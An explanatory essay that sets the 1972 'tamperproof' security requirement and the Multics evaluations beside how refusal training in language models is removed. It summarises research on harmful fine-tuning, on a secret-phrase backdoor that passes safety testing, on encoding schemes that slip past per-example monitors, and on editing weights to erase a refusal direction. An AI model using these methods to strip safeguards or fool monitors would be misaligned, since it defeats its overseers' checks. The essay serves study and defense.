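# Tamperproof protection and safety behavior stored in model weights

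## What "tamperproof" meant in 1972 and how a security kernel achieved it

In computer security, a protection is tamperproof if nobody it constrains can change it. The requirement comes from a 1972 report by a panel of experts for the United States Air Force, and it applies to any mechanism that decides who may read a file, run a program or use a device. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a newer kind of protection. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, and the training stores that behavior in the same billions of numbers that let the model translate a letter or write a program. People who can alter the numbers can weaken or remove the behavior, and others get past it with a cleverly worded request. The remedies developers have tried include training models to withstand alteration, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training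 text, and putting the protection outside the model. The 1972 requirement is useful for comparing these remedies because who can change a protection is a matter of fact.

### Hostile users

Early computers ran one person's job at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, with their programs and data side by side in its memory. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the American military's worry about this to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that designers had to treat users' programs as hostile. The armed services either cleared every user of a machine for the most secret material on it or bought separate machines. The 1972 panel estimated that this wasted $100 million a year in the Air Force alone.

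Major Roger Schell of the Air Force commissioned the panel's study in February 1972 because he wanted solutions to the problems an earlier task force had listed. The resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), centers on what the panel called the malicious user, somebody with a valid account who writes programs to subvert the operating system, the program that controls the machine. A locked computer room doesn't stop such a person. Twenty years later, *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* (Tinto, 1992) paraphrased the panel's question as what kind of computer system can guarantee security whatever its users do, including hostile acts.

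Testing and patching did not seem likely to make systems secure. Anderson reported that every known "tiger team" of authorized attackers had broken into the existing system it targeted. Even if a team had found no holes, the system might still have had some.

The panel started from an idealized component, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject to reach a protected object. A subject is an active party, such as a user or a program running on a user's behalf. An object is anything a subject may try to reach, including data, other programs, disk drives, and stretches of memory. A program can be both, since other programs may try to start or stop it. The monitor's rules can be written as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists the permitted uses.

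Any real mechanism that did the reference monitor's job had to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamperproof.
- The system must invoke it every time.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The panel thought the first requirement obvious, since the mechanism's decisions are worthless if somebody can tamper with it. The reason for the second is less obvious. If a system suspends the check for a few trusted utilities, those utilities become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamperproof and small enough to verify. The third is needed because nobody can justify certifying a system as secure without being able to examine the whole mechanism.

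The panel used Honeywell's GCOS III operating system as an example of failure. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs needed the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Even if the supervisor counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system was not tamperproof either, since attackers had already broken into it a number of times.

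Later writers restated the requirements. Walker, in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, called them complete, isolated and correct. By "isolated" he meant safe from modification or interference by any other software within the system, which is narrower than safety from everyone. Tinto wrote that the monitor's code, its data structures and the databases on which it relies must all be out of a subject's reach, so an attacker who falsifies the data without touching the code has still tampered. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, points out that the concept has nothing to do with whether the policy is a good one, so even a perfect reference monitor can enforce a foolish policy.

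The panel proposed to build all this with a security kernel, the software part of the reference monitor. Designers would gather the checks scattered through a large operating system into one small core that runs directly on the hardware. The rest of the operating system would run on top of the kernel, which would restrict it like any other software.

### One file read

Multics, a time-sharing system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped develop and Honeywell sold, had the parts of a security kernel. It had no security kernel in the strict sense, because its supervisor was too big to verify. Schell and a lieutenant, Paul Karger, examined the parts for the Air Force between March 1972 and June 1973 and published the result in *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974). *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprinted the report with a commentary. Their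 description of Multics is detailed enough to trace a single memory read.

In their example, a file named ALPHA has an access list that lets a user named Jones read it and lets Smith, a system administrator, do anything to it. Jones runs a program that tries to read ALPHA.

1. *The request.* The program runs in the processor's restricted state. It can touch only those stretches of memory, or segments, for which the machine holds a descriptor, a short entry with the segment's location and a few bits for reading, writing and executing. It has no descriptor for ALPHA yet, so it calls the supervisor.
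2. *The switch.* The call goes through a gate, which is a fixed entry point into ring 0, the innermost of eight levels of privilege. Jones's program can pick a gate, but it cannot pick where in the supervisor's code to land.
3. *The check.* The supervisor does not rely on the program to identify its user. When Jones logged in with his password, the system wrote his identity into a record that only privileged code can reach. The supervisor compares this record with ALPHA's access list.
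4. *The decision.* The supervisor writes a descriptor for ALPHA into the table that governs Jones's program, with reading switched on and writing switched off, and returns control at the lower level of privilege.
5. *The read.* On this reference and on every later one, the processor finds the descriptor and tests the bits. If the program tries to write to ALPHA, the processor stops it.

Jones's program might try to rewrite the check instead of passing it. The obvious target is the table of descriptors, but that table is itself a segment, and its own descriptor denies access to ordinary programs. The program might try to point the processor at a forged table, but the instruction for that works only in the privileged state. Only privileged code can reach the identity record, and users cannot directly touch the directory that holds ALPHA's access list. The check therefore protects all of its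 own parts, and this works because the hardware refuses the critical instructions to unprivileged programs. In practice, tamperproofing meant this combination of protected memory and privileged instructions.

These protections still allowed the rules to change. In the same example, Jones has no access to a second file, BETA, but he has permission to modify the directory that contains it, so he can grant himself access whenever he likes. This is not tampering, because somebody with authority over the directory gave Jones the power to change the rule, and the mechanism enforces the new rule just as it enforced the old one. Anyone assessing how well BETA is protected therefore has to look at the directory as well as the file.

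### What the evaluation of Multics found

Multics was about the best system available, so its failure is instructive. Karger and Schell worked part-time, with less than half of one person's effort, and aimed to find one weakness in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They debugged each attack on a copy of Multics at an Air Force center in Rome, New York, and then used it on the MIT machine. They later stressed that they had no privileged accounts on the MIT machine and that any user at MIT could read the source code.

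They found more than they had aimed for. The flaws illustrate three different ways in which a protection can fail.

The first is that somebody avoids the check. Karger and Schell wrote a program that tried to break a hardware rule once a minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours over a year to see whether components ever failed at random. None did, but they found that one unusual arrangement of instructions made the processor read or write a segment without checking the permission bits. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification to the MIT processor, which engineers then copied to every other site. This is bypass, and it violates the second requirement even though the descriptors were all present and correct.

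A check can also give the wrong result even when nobody has modified or bypassed it. When a user's program asks ring 0 to deliver an answer at some address, the supervisor has to confirm that the user may write there. Otherwise the user could trick privileged code into overwriting a protected segment. Multics had a routine for this, but Karger and Schell showed that a user could construct an address that led to a harmless place the first time the machine followed it, for the check, and to a forbidden place the second time, for the write. MIT fixed this in February 1973 by banning the type of address involved. Karger and Schell called the fix "rather brute force" because it left the general problem unsolved.

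The remaining failure is tampering in the strict sense. Some privileged code still relied on an assumption that the designers had dropped years earlier, and this let Karger and Schell plant two instructions of their own in an unused part of privileged memory. With those instructions they could read or change any word in the machine. They changed the identity record from step 3, which the designers had meant to be unforgeable. The supervisor still compared names with access lists correctly, but the name was now false, so the evaluators could pose as anyone, including the system's administrator and its security officer. They had altered a piece of data that the check relied on, without changing the supervisor's checking code or any access list. Tinto later took care to include this case.

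Real attacks combine these failures. The forged identity, for example, depended on an earlier mistake in the code. Still, each failure needs a different repair. Routing every access through the check prevents bypass, and improving the check corrects wrong decisions. Neither prevents tampering, which requires isolating the check.

Honeywell's next processor, the 6180, built the rings into hardware and so blocked the software attacks on the older machine, but it brought new flaws. Karger and Schell reported that one of them took less than five working hours to exploit once it was identified. They demonstrated it to Honeywell in September 1973 by putting an illegal message on the operator's console at the company's own plant. Honeywell did not find the cause until March 1974.

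The Air Force had an interest in the outcome, because Honeywell had declined a project to improve Multics on the ground that it was already secure enough, and the Air Force wanted evidence to the contrary. But the evaluators did break in, and they delayed publication until the holes they described had been repaired. There is also corroboration from the Multics side. *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974), circulated to colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, listed problems that people had reported and verified but that had not yet been fixed at MIT.

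Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was "not certifiably secure" and that the Air Force should not open it to users without clearances. They also thought its design principles were significantly better than those of its contemporaries, good enough for a closed environment in which everyone held a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and a sound base for a more secure system.

Attempts to build security kernels had mixed results. A project to rebuild Multics around one lost its Air Force funding in August 1976, and an improved Multics without the kernel earned a middling grade, B2, in the government's 1985 evaluation. Engineers did finish other kernels that aimed at the top grade, A1. Karger and Schell cite one for the VAX computer and another, GEMSOS, that the National Security Agency certified and that ran on ordinary x86 processors. They say the kernel approach works but the market mostly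 ignored it. Karger and Schell are not neutral, since MacKenzie and Pottinger credit Schell with formulating both the reference monitor and the security kernel. Even the approach's supporters did not claim it was perfect. Irvine calls the reference monitor an ideal that real systems only approximate, and Walker wrote that no security measure, physical or computational, comes with a 100 per cent guarantee.

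### The owner of the machine

A kernel that met all three requirements would withstand attacks by subjects, but not by a person with physical access to the machine. Anderson states that the concept presupposes that the system reliably identifies its users, that guards and locks protect the machine and its storage media, that communication lines are safe, and that the hardware works. Walker adds that a trusted operating system relies on existing physical and administrative security and does not replace it.

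Multics, for example, loaded its ring 0 software from a system tape every time the machine started, so whoever prepared the tape decided what the supervisor was. Descriptors and privileged instructions could not prevent this, because they only start to work once the supervisor is running. Karger and Schell tested this route by planting a trap door (a hidden way in) in the copy of Multics that MIT used for development, leaving it one instruction short of being harmful. Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon. Although the 1974 report hinted at the trap door, nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an intensive audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message.

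So "tamperproof" always means tamperproof against certain parties. The 1972 requirement covered tampering by users and their programs, but not by the people who build the system, distribute it or possess the hardware. For example, a buyer who takes a Multics machine home can load any tape.

"Tamperproof" is often confused with "tamper resistant", and the panel itself used the second term in one passage where it plainly meant the first. A mechanism either is or isn't tamperproof against a given list of parties, while tamper resistance is a matter of degree, measured by how much time, money or computing it takes to modify the protection. Resistance can be enough, as with a locked door that needs to hold only until the watchman comes by. Walker doubted that this reasoning applies to computers, because an intruder who knows of a flaw can exploit it quickly and repeatedly, with little risk of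 detection. Resistance gives much less protection if the work is needed only once and the result is easy to copy.

Tamper-evident protection reveals tampering but does not prevent it. In a modest version of this, Multics stamped each segment with the time of its last modification, and the staff who maintained the program libraries occasionally checked the stamps for changes they had not made. Karger and Schell found that they could alter a file and then put the old date back, using a routine that Multics provided for restoring files from backup tapes, which showed that evidence of tampering is reliable only if it is itself protected.

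### Where a language model keeps its refusals

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text split into short pieces and computes a probability for each piece that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The weights are the function's constants, learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The activations are the intermediate values the computer calculates while turning a particular input into an output. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. The computer calculates new activations on each run, and they depend on every word of the input.

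The weights get their values from training. A program feeds the model a passage, measures how poorly the model predicted each next piece, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enormous amounts of text, this produces a base model, which can continue nearly any kind of writing, including instructions its developer would rather it did not give. Fine-tuning continues the training from the finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, and can cost a tiny fraction as much as the original training. Refusal training is fine-tuning by the developer, using either examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with help, or a scoring system that rewards the same pattern.

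The finished model contains no list of forbidden requests and no component that looks one up. It lacks nearly all the protection mechanisms described for Multics. No descriptor marks some weights as off limits, and no privileged state separates the code that checks from the program that asks. The developer added the refusals by adjusting weights, and anyone else who can adjust the weights can change them the same way. Anything the model learned about dangerous subjects is also stored in those weights, so the check is not isolated from what it protects.

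Size is a further difficulty. Karger and Schell recalled that the ring 0 supervisor of 1973 took up about 628,000 bytes, which people at the time considered very large. A model with 20 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up about 30,000 times as much space at one byte per weight. An auditor can read each of the supervisor's instructions and know what it does, but can't do the same with individual weights.

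How exposed the weights are depends on where the model runs. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user sends text through a website or a programming interface. The user is a subject in the panel's sense, and ordinary access controls guard the file of weights much as Multics guarded ALPHA. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider's machines adjust a private copy of the weights that the customer never sees. Like Jones with his permission over BETA's directory, the customer changes what the protection does through a channel that the provider opened on purpose. A provider can also run a safety classifier alongside the model. The classifier is a separate model or probe that inspects requests, responses or activations and can block an answer. Software that checks each action of an AI agent before carrying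 it out is closer still to the 1972 design.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. They can also fine-tune it, edit its weights directly, or leave out any filter that the developer recommended. In the terms of 1972, this person is like a buyer who has a Multics machine at home, rather than a subject.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It changes the model's activations but not its weights, so whether it counts as tampering or as causing a wrong decision depends on whether one considers the activations part of the protection.

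Multics and a refusal-trained model both have a rule, a stored mechanism that implements it, and a working state that exists only while the machine runs.

| | Multics | Refusal-trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The access list for each file | The developer's policy on what to refuse, which the weights hold only as a learned approximation |
| Stored parameters | The supervisor's code on the system tape | The weights |
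| Working state | The record of the user's identity and the descriptors in memory | The activations |

In Multics, different people had power over each row. Jones could change some access lists, the maintenance staff controlled the tape, and only privileged code was supposed to touch the identity record. A single answer to "is it tamperproof?" would have left out most of these differences, and it leaves out as much for a language model. An assessment of any protection should identify separately who can change its rule, its stored parameters, and its working state.

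## Fine-tuning through a provider's service: GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting outside developers fine-tune its GPT-3.5 Turbo model over the internet. Developers supply example conversations, and the weights stay on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way.

OpenAI changes the weights on its own servers for the customer, much as the Multics supervisor acted for the programs that called it, and this is safe only if OpenAI checks what the customer submits. To sell this service and still protect the model's refusals, a provider must therefore be able to tell, from the training examples or the resulting model, how the training affects those refusals.

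According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a training file needs at least ten examples, and 50 to 100 are often enough for an improvement. Customers like such small files because they can teach a model a house style in an afternoon.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Two months after the launch, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on small training files could weaken a model's refusals. They worked as ordinary customers, who could choose only the training data and the number of passes through it. They ran similar experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, for comparison.

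They measured the effect with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. None of these requests appeared in the training files. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored each answer against the policy from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

Qi and colleagues tried three kinds of training file. The first held 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each with an answer that complied. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of these cost less than $0.20. The second held ten harmless conversations that recast the model as an assistant that puts obedience first. The third was a large public dataset that honest customers might use. They tried Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images.

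| Training file | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient identity" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

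The starting rates differ between rows because each kind of file came with its own system prompt, which affects how often the model refuses. Qi and colleagues kept each prompt the same before and after tuning, so the prompts don't explain the increases.

In the first row, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 6 fully harmful answers out of 330 to about 293 after fine-tuning. The tuned copies still did well on harmless tasks, and a few scored slightly better than before, so an attacker loses little or no quality.

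The last three rows are more surprising because they involved no attack. A single pass over Alpaca with Meta's recommended settings raised Llama's harmful answers from 1 in 330 to 53 in 330. More aggressive settings generally made the damage worse, though extra passes did not always. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than the rest, and Qi and colleagues could not say whether the cause was the original safety training or the text the models had learned from. They warned that a company tuning a model for a schoolchildren's tutoring app should not assume that the original model's refusals remain.

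I would be cautious about the exact figures. A language model did the grading, and a score of 5 means that an answer fully violated a policy, not that it was dangerous in practice. Qi and colleagues called their assessment of harm somewhat conceptual. Both models are also old. But a jump from 1.8% to 88.8% is too large for grading errors to explain, and I put more weight on its size than on any comparison between rows.

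### Why a few examples were enough

Fine-tuning looks for a change to the weights that makes the customer's desired answers more probable. Qi and colleagues write this as a minimization. If θ stands for all the weights of the original model and Δθ for the change, the training searches for the Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

For each example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction, uᵢ is the user's message, aᵢ is the answer the customer wants, and p is the probability that the changed model gives to that answer. The negative logarithm is large when this probability is low, so the sum shrinks as the model becomes more likely to produce the customer's answers.

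The sum runs only over the customer's examples. If they contain no refusals, a change that destroys the old refusals can score as well as one that keeps them, and nothing in the procedure favors keeping them. Δθ may also alter any weight, including those that produce refusals, since no descriptor protects them.

To reduce costs, many services limit how fine-tuning can change a model's weights. Microsoft, for instance, tells customers it uses low-rank adaptation, which replaces the full table of weight changes with a much simpler one that takes less computing to find. This restricts the form of the change but doesn't separate refusals from skills.

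None of this explains why so few examples had such a broad effect. The developers had used thousands or millions of data points to instill the refusals, yet on Llama the ten-example attack took only five small adjustments to the weights. Qi and colleagues concluded that refusal training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Their second kind of file supports this, because ten conversations without any harmful content can't have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo how to do anything harmful. Any harmful content it produced afterwards must have drawn on what was already in the weights, and the training only changed whether the model would produce it. They did not look inside the models to confirm this.

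For the harmless datasets, they offered two possible explanations but did not test one against the other. Further training may overwrite behavior that the new examples don't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or thousands of examples in which the model helps may conflict directly with its habit of refusing.

Adding refusals to the training file preserved some of the model's safety behavior. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into the file of 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding ten refusals to the ten "obedient identity" examples lowered the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. With Alpaca the rate fell less, from 31.8% to roughly 20%. The rate stayed above its starting level in every case. A provider can add refusals to every customer's training file because it runs the training.

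### Screening the examples and testing the result

Providers mostly rely on inspection. OpenAI already screened training files in 2023. According to its later documentation, it rejects a file with too many examples that violate its policies, and it tests the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI says it sets a pass threshold for each category of harm and blocks the model from deployment if too many test answers in a category fail. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) adds that the company keeps running automated safety tests on tuned models and monitors how customers use them.

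In 2023, OpenAI's filter for training data flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 plainly harmful examples. In their tests, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 requests and 21 of the 100 answers, and two tools from other developers did about as badly or worse. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when given the policy and asked to judge them. So a better filter was already available and could have stopped the crudest version of the attack.

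Filtering the training data would not have stopped the other cases. None of the tools Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten "obedient identity" examples. A filter would find nothing to remove from Alpaca because its examples are harmless. Qi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might deliberately look for the harmless data that does the most damage to a model's safety.

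Testing the finished model seems a better check because it can show that the model now answers requests it used to refuse, whatever the training file looked like. It should catch accidental damage too. But an attacker can prepare for the test. Qi and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests as usual unless they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test, not far from the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the phrase was included. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could miss this behavior, just as Honeywell's staff shipped Karger and Schell's trap door to the Pentagon without noticing it. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, which helps an honest customer whose model has deteriorated by accident.

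### Examples that are harmless one at a time

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that one common type of filter can't be improved enough to catch subtle files. These "pointwise" filters judge one training example, or one exchange with the finished model, at a time. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

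The argument rests on two facts about ordinary use. First, providers allow requests that contain harmful text as long as the user wants something harmless done with it, such as translating or classifying it. A provider that banned this would lose useful customers, including online forum moderators. Second, a model can usually give the same answer in several equally natural ways.

An attacker can train the model so that its choice among natural answers carries hidden information. Four possible answers can indicate one of the four options in a multiple-choice question, and in general a choice among k answers encodes log₂ k bits. The user's request is permitted, and the untuned model might well have given the same reply. Nobody can see from a single exchange which reply stands for which option.

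A pointwise filter then can't stop the attack without also blocking the identical exchange when it comes from an honest customer. A more sophisticated pointwise filter has the same problem, because the information that separates the two cases isn't in its input.

Earlier attacks were easier to detect. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues taught models to converse in a cipher, which hides the content but looks odd. They expected attackers and defenders to keep outdoing each other, but Davies and colleagues think a defender who uses only pointwise monitors will lose.

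They tested the argument on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service, using 1,035 training examples with questions about improvised explosives and copyright violation. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the training. On new questions, the tuned GPT-4o chose the correct option 98.4% of the time for explosives and 100% for copyright. The team then built stricter monitors than OpenAI's by instructing o1-mini to flag policy violations and anything suspicious. Against these monitors, one version of the attack still scored 96.7% and 100%, and the other scored 82.0% and 87.2%. Halawi and colleagues' two cipher attacks fell to between 16.4% and 34.4%.

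Even if a provider banned harmful text from training files, a fine-tuned model might still answer harmful questions. Davies and colleagues repeated the experiment with training files made from general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o still answered between 69% and 97% of the harmful questions correctly with both monitors running.

The result is strong but narrow. Davies and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and they describe a way to extract free text but did not try it. They took as correct the answers on which several commercial models agreed, so the attack brought out knowledge that other models could also supply. The attacker needs a stock of similar questions with known answers. They say their attack isn't the most practical one, and they published it partly to discourage reliance on a defense with a known limit.

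The argument also leaves open whether a provider could find the pattern by analyzing a customer's whole file at once. Davies and colleagues made this harder by letting each option correspond to as many as nine different replies, and GPT-4o mini learned the scheme with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that whole-file analysis would be difficult, but they did not build a detector to test it. Such a detector would have to find a faint pattern in files that may contain many legitimate examples.

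Simpler attacks were enough in 2025. In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, reported that fine-tuning could still remove the safeguards from models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for tuning.

### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is now ending the service. The schedule is in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page on which it lists what it is retiring:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
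- From July 2, 2026, the same applied to organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

According to OpenAI, existing tuned copies keep running until it retires the models they came from. It has set that date as October 23, 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer who starts tuning GPT-4o in the first week of January 2027 will have less than two weeks to use the result.

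OpenAI gives no reason on that page, but it gave one in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones did, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same wording. Both sources are blogs of companies that sell AI tools, but the explanation fits what some developers say about their own work. Sawers cites an AI consultant who finds fine-tuning effective but too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. The sources offer no evidence for a different reason.

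Other companies still sell fine-tuning in 2026. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Foundry platform, stopped accepting new customers for GPT-4o fine-tuning on March 31, 2026. It told customers that training would continue until at least September 30, 2026, and that tuned copies would run until March 31, 2027. Sawers reported in May that Google still offered tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and that Amazon offered tuning of Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. He does not say which versions of the models can be tuned, or what checks the two companies apply.

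Services that hand over the tuned weights are also growing. In July 2026 the cloud company Crusoe announced that it would tune open-weight models on its own machines and give customers the finished weights to run anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Crusoe cannot block a model or monitor its use once the customer has the weights. The service offers convenience rather than access, since anyone could already download the original weights.

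### Who can write to the weights

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept private, and Llama, whose weights Meta published. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its refusals than Llama did. Keeping the weights private did not protect the refusals as long as OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model.

As of May 7, 2026, organizations that had never used OpenAI's fine-tuning service could no longer train models through it. The models' refusals remained as fragile as before, so the protection came entirely from control of write access to the weights and not from refusal training.

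Whether the weights meet the 1972 panel's first requirement, that they be tamperproof, depends on what a customer is allowed to do. They are not tamperproof against customers who may fine-tune them, and Qi and colleagues measured the cost of changing them at under 20 cents. Screening and testing raise that cost, but nobody has measured well by how much. The stored weights are tamperproof against customers who may only send text, as ALPHA's access list was. This protection doesn't extend to OpenAI's own staff or to somebody who steals the file, and anyone who can type a prompt can still affect the activations.

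The provider also keeps control of a model after someone has tampered with it. Each tuned copy is private to one customer, so tampering with it doesn't affect anyone else's model, and the provider can monitor how the copy is used or switch it off. When OpenAI retires GPT-3.5 Turbo, every tuned copy stops working, including those tuned to answer harmful requests, whereas Meta can't disable copies of Llama that people have downloaded.

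## Editing refusals out of published weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama. In 2024, researchers found a way to remove refusals without training. They showed that refusal in many open-weight models depended on a single direction in the activations, and that editing the weights directly could disable it.

### A direction for refusal

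A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. The list marks a point in a space with one dimension per activation, just as three numbers mark a point in ordinary space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the activations, and a single number measures how far the model's current state lies along it. Earlier researchers had found directions that track, for example, whether a statement is true or what language a text is in.

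In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether refusal works the same way. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they compared the activations for harmful and harmless instructions and picked out one direction that separated the two groups. They then ran two tests of whether this direction caused refusals or merely accompanied them.

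To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, Arditi and colleagues erased it, keeping the models' state at zero along that direction, and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. With the direction erased, the models refused far fewer, and a separate safety classifier judged many of the answers unsafe.

The other test was whether adding the direction was enough to cause refusals. When it was added to the activations while the models handled 100 harmless instructions, the models began refusing those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

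Both tests changed the activations of a running model. Arditi and colleagues also showed mathematically that editing the weights can have exactly the same effect as the erasure. The edit is permanent, so anyone who loads the altered file gets a model without the direction. The team estimated that it would cost under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Unlike the fine-tuning attack, the edit required no examples of harmful answers.

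The effect of the edit varied with the model and the system prompt. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78.0%, compared with 8.5% for the original. The edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% without Meta's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, but to only 4.4% with it. The 62.9% figure matters more in practice, because whoever runs a downloaded model also chooses its system prompt.

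The edited models lost very little general ability. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit for the largest model in each family. MMLU tests broad knowledge, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7% → 51.8% | 32.0% → 31.3% | 47.1% → 44.7% |
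| Yi 34B | 74.9% → 73.5% | 65.0% → 65.5% | 55.4% → 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0% → 63.1% | 53.0% → 54.5% | 52.8% → 51.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 91.2% → 90.8% | 61.8% → 59.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2% → 76.5% | 75.5% → 76.3% | 56.4% → 55.0% |

Only scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so Arditi and colleagues did not find the drop surprising. They used several measures of quality because they thought each was flawed in some way.

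They also called the work an existence proof. They had not tested the leading proprietary models, and their method for finding the direction was probably not the best. They also did not know what the direction represents. They named it for its effect, but it might represent something like "harm" or "danger", which then leads the model to refuse.

### Several directions, and what they change

Later researchers have confirmed that such edits work, but they dispute that refusal comes down to a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of comparing averages. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₙ such that any mixture

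r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

also controlled refusal. Geometrically, these mixtures fill a cone. Larger models in the Qwen family appeared to support cones with more dimensions.

Perpendicular directions could still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one such direction weakened another later in the computation, so they required that erasing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every stage. Several directions met this requirement and still controlled refusal, though each additional one worked less well than the last. In a small Gemma model, erasing four or more of these directions together removed refusals more effectively than erasing the original single direction.

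Several independent refusal mechanisms help the attacker here, because erasing just one was often enough to get harmful answers, and a person who holds the weights can erase the others too. The directions found by optimization also lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less on average, so part of the loss that Arditi and colleagues measured came from an imprecise choice of direction.

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a question is incomplete or requires an ability the model lacks. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close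 to perpendicular.

Ten of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues strengthened them. Each made all three models refuse at least 85% of the test requests, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. The direction for incomplete questions did the same in Gemma 2, but it had a modest effect in Llama 3 and did not increase refusals in Qwen. Erasing the directions produced larger differences. In Gemma 2, no direction computed from a single kind of refusal undid more than about 14% of refusals in a common pool of prompts, while a direction computed from all 11 kinds undid 81%. The combined direction undid 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues concluded that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features that determine style and subject.

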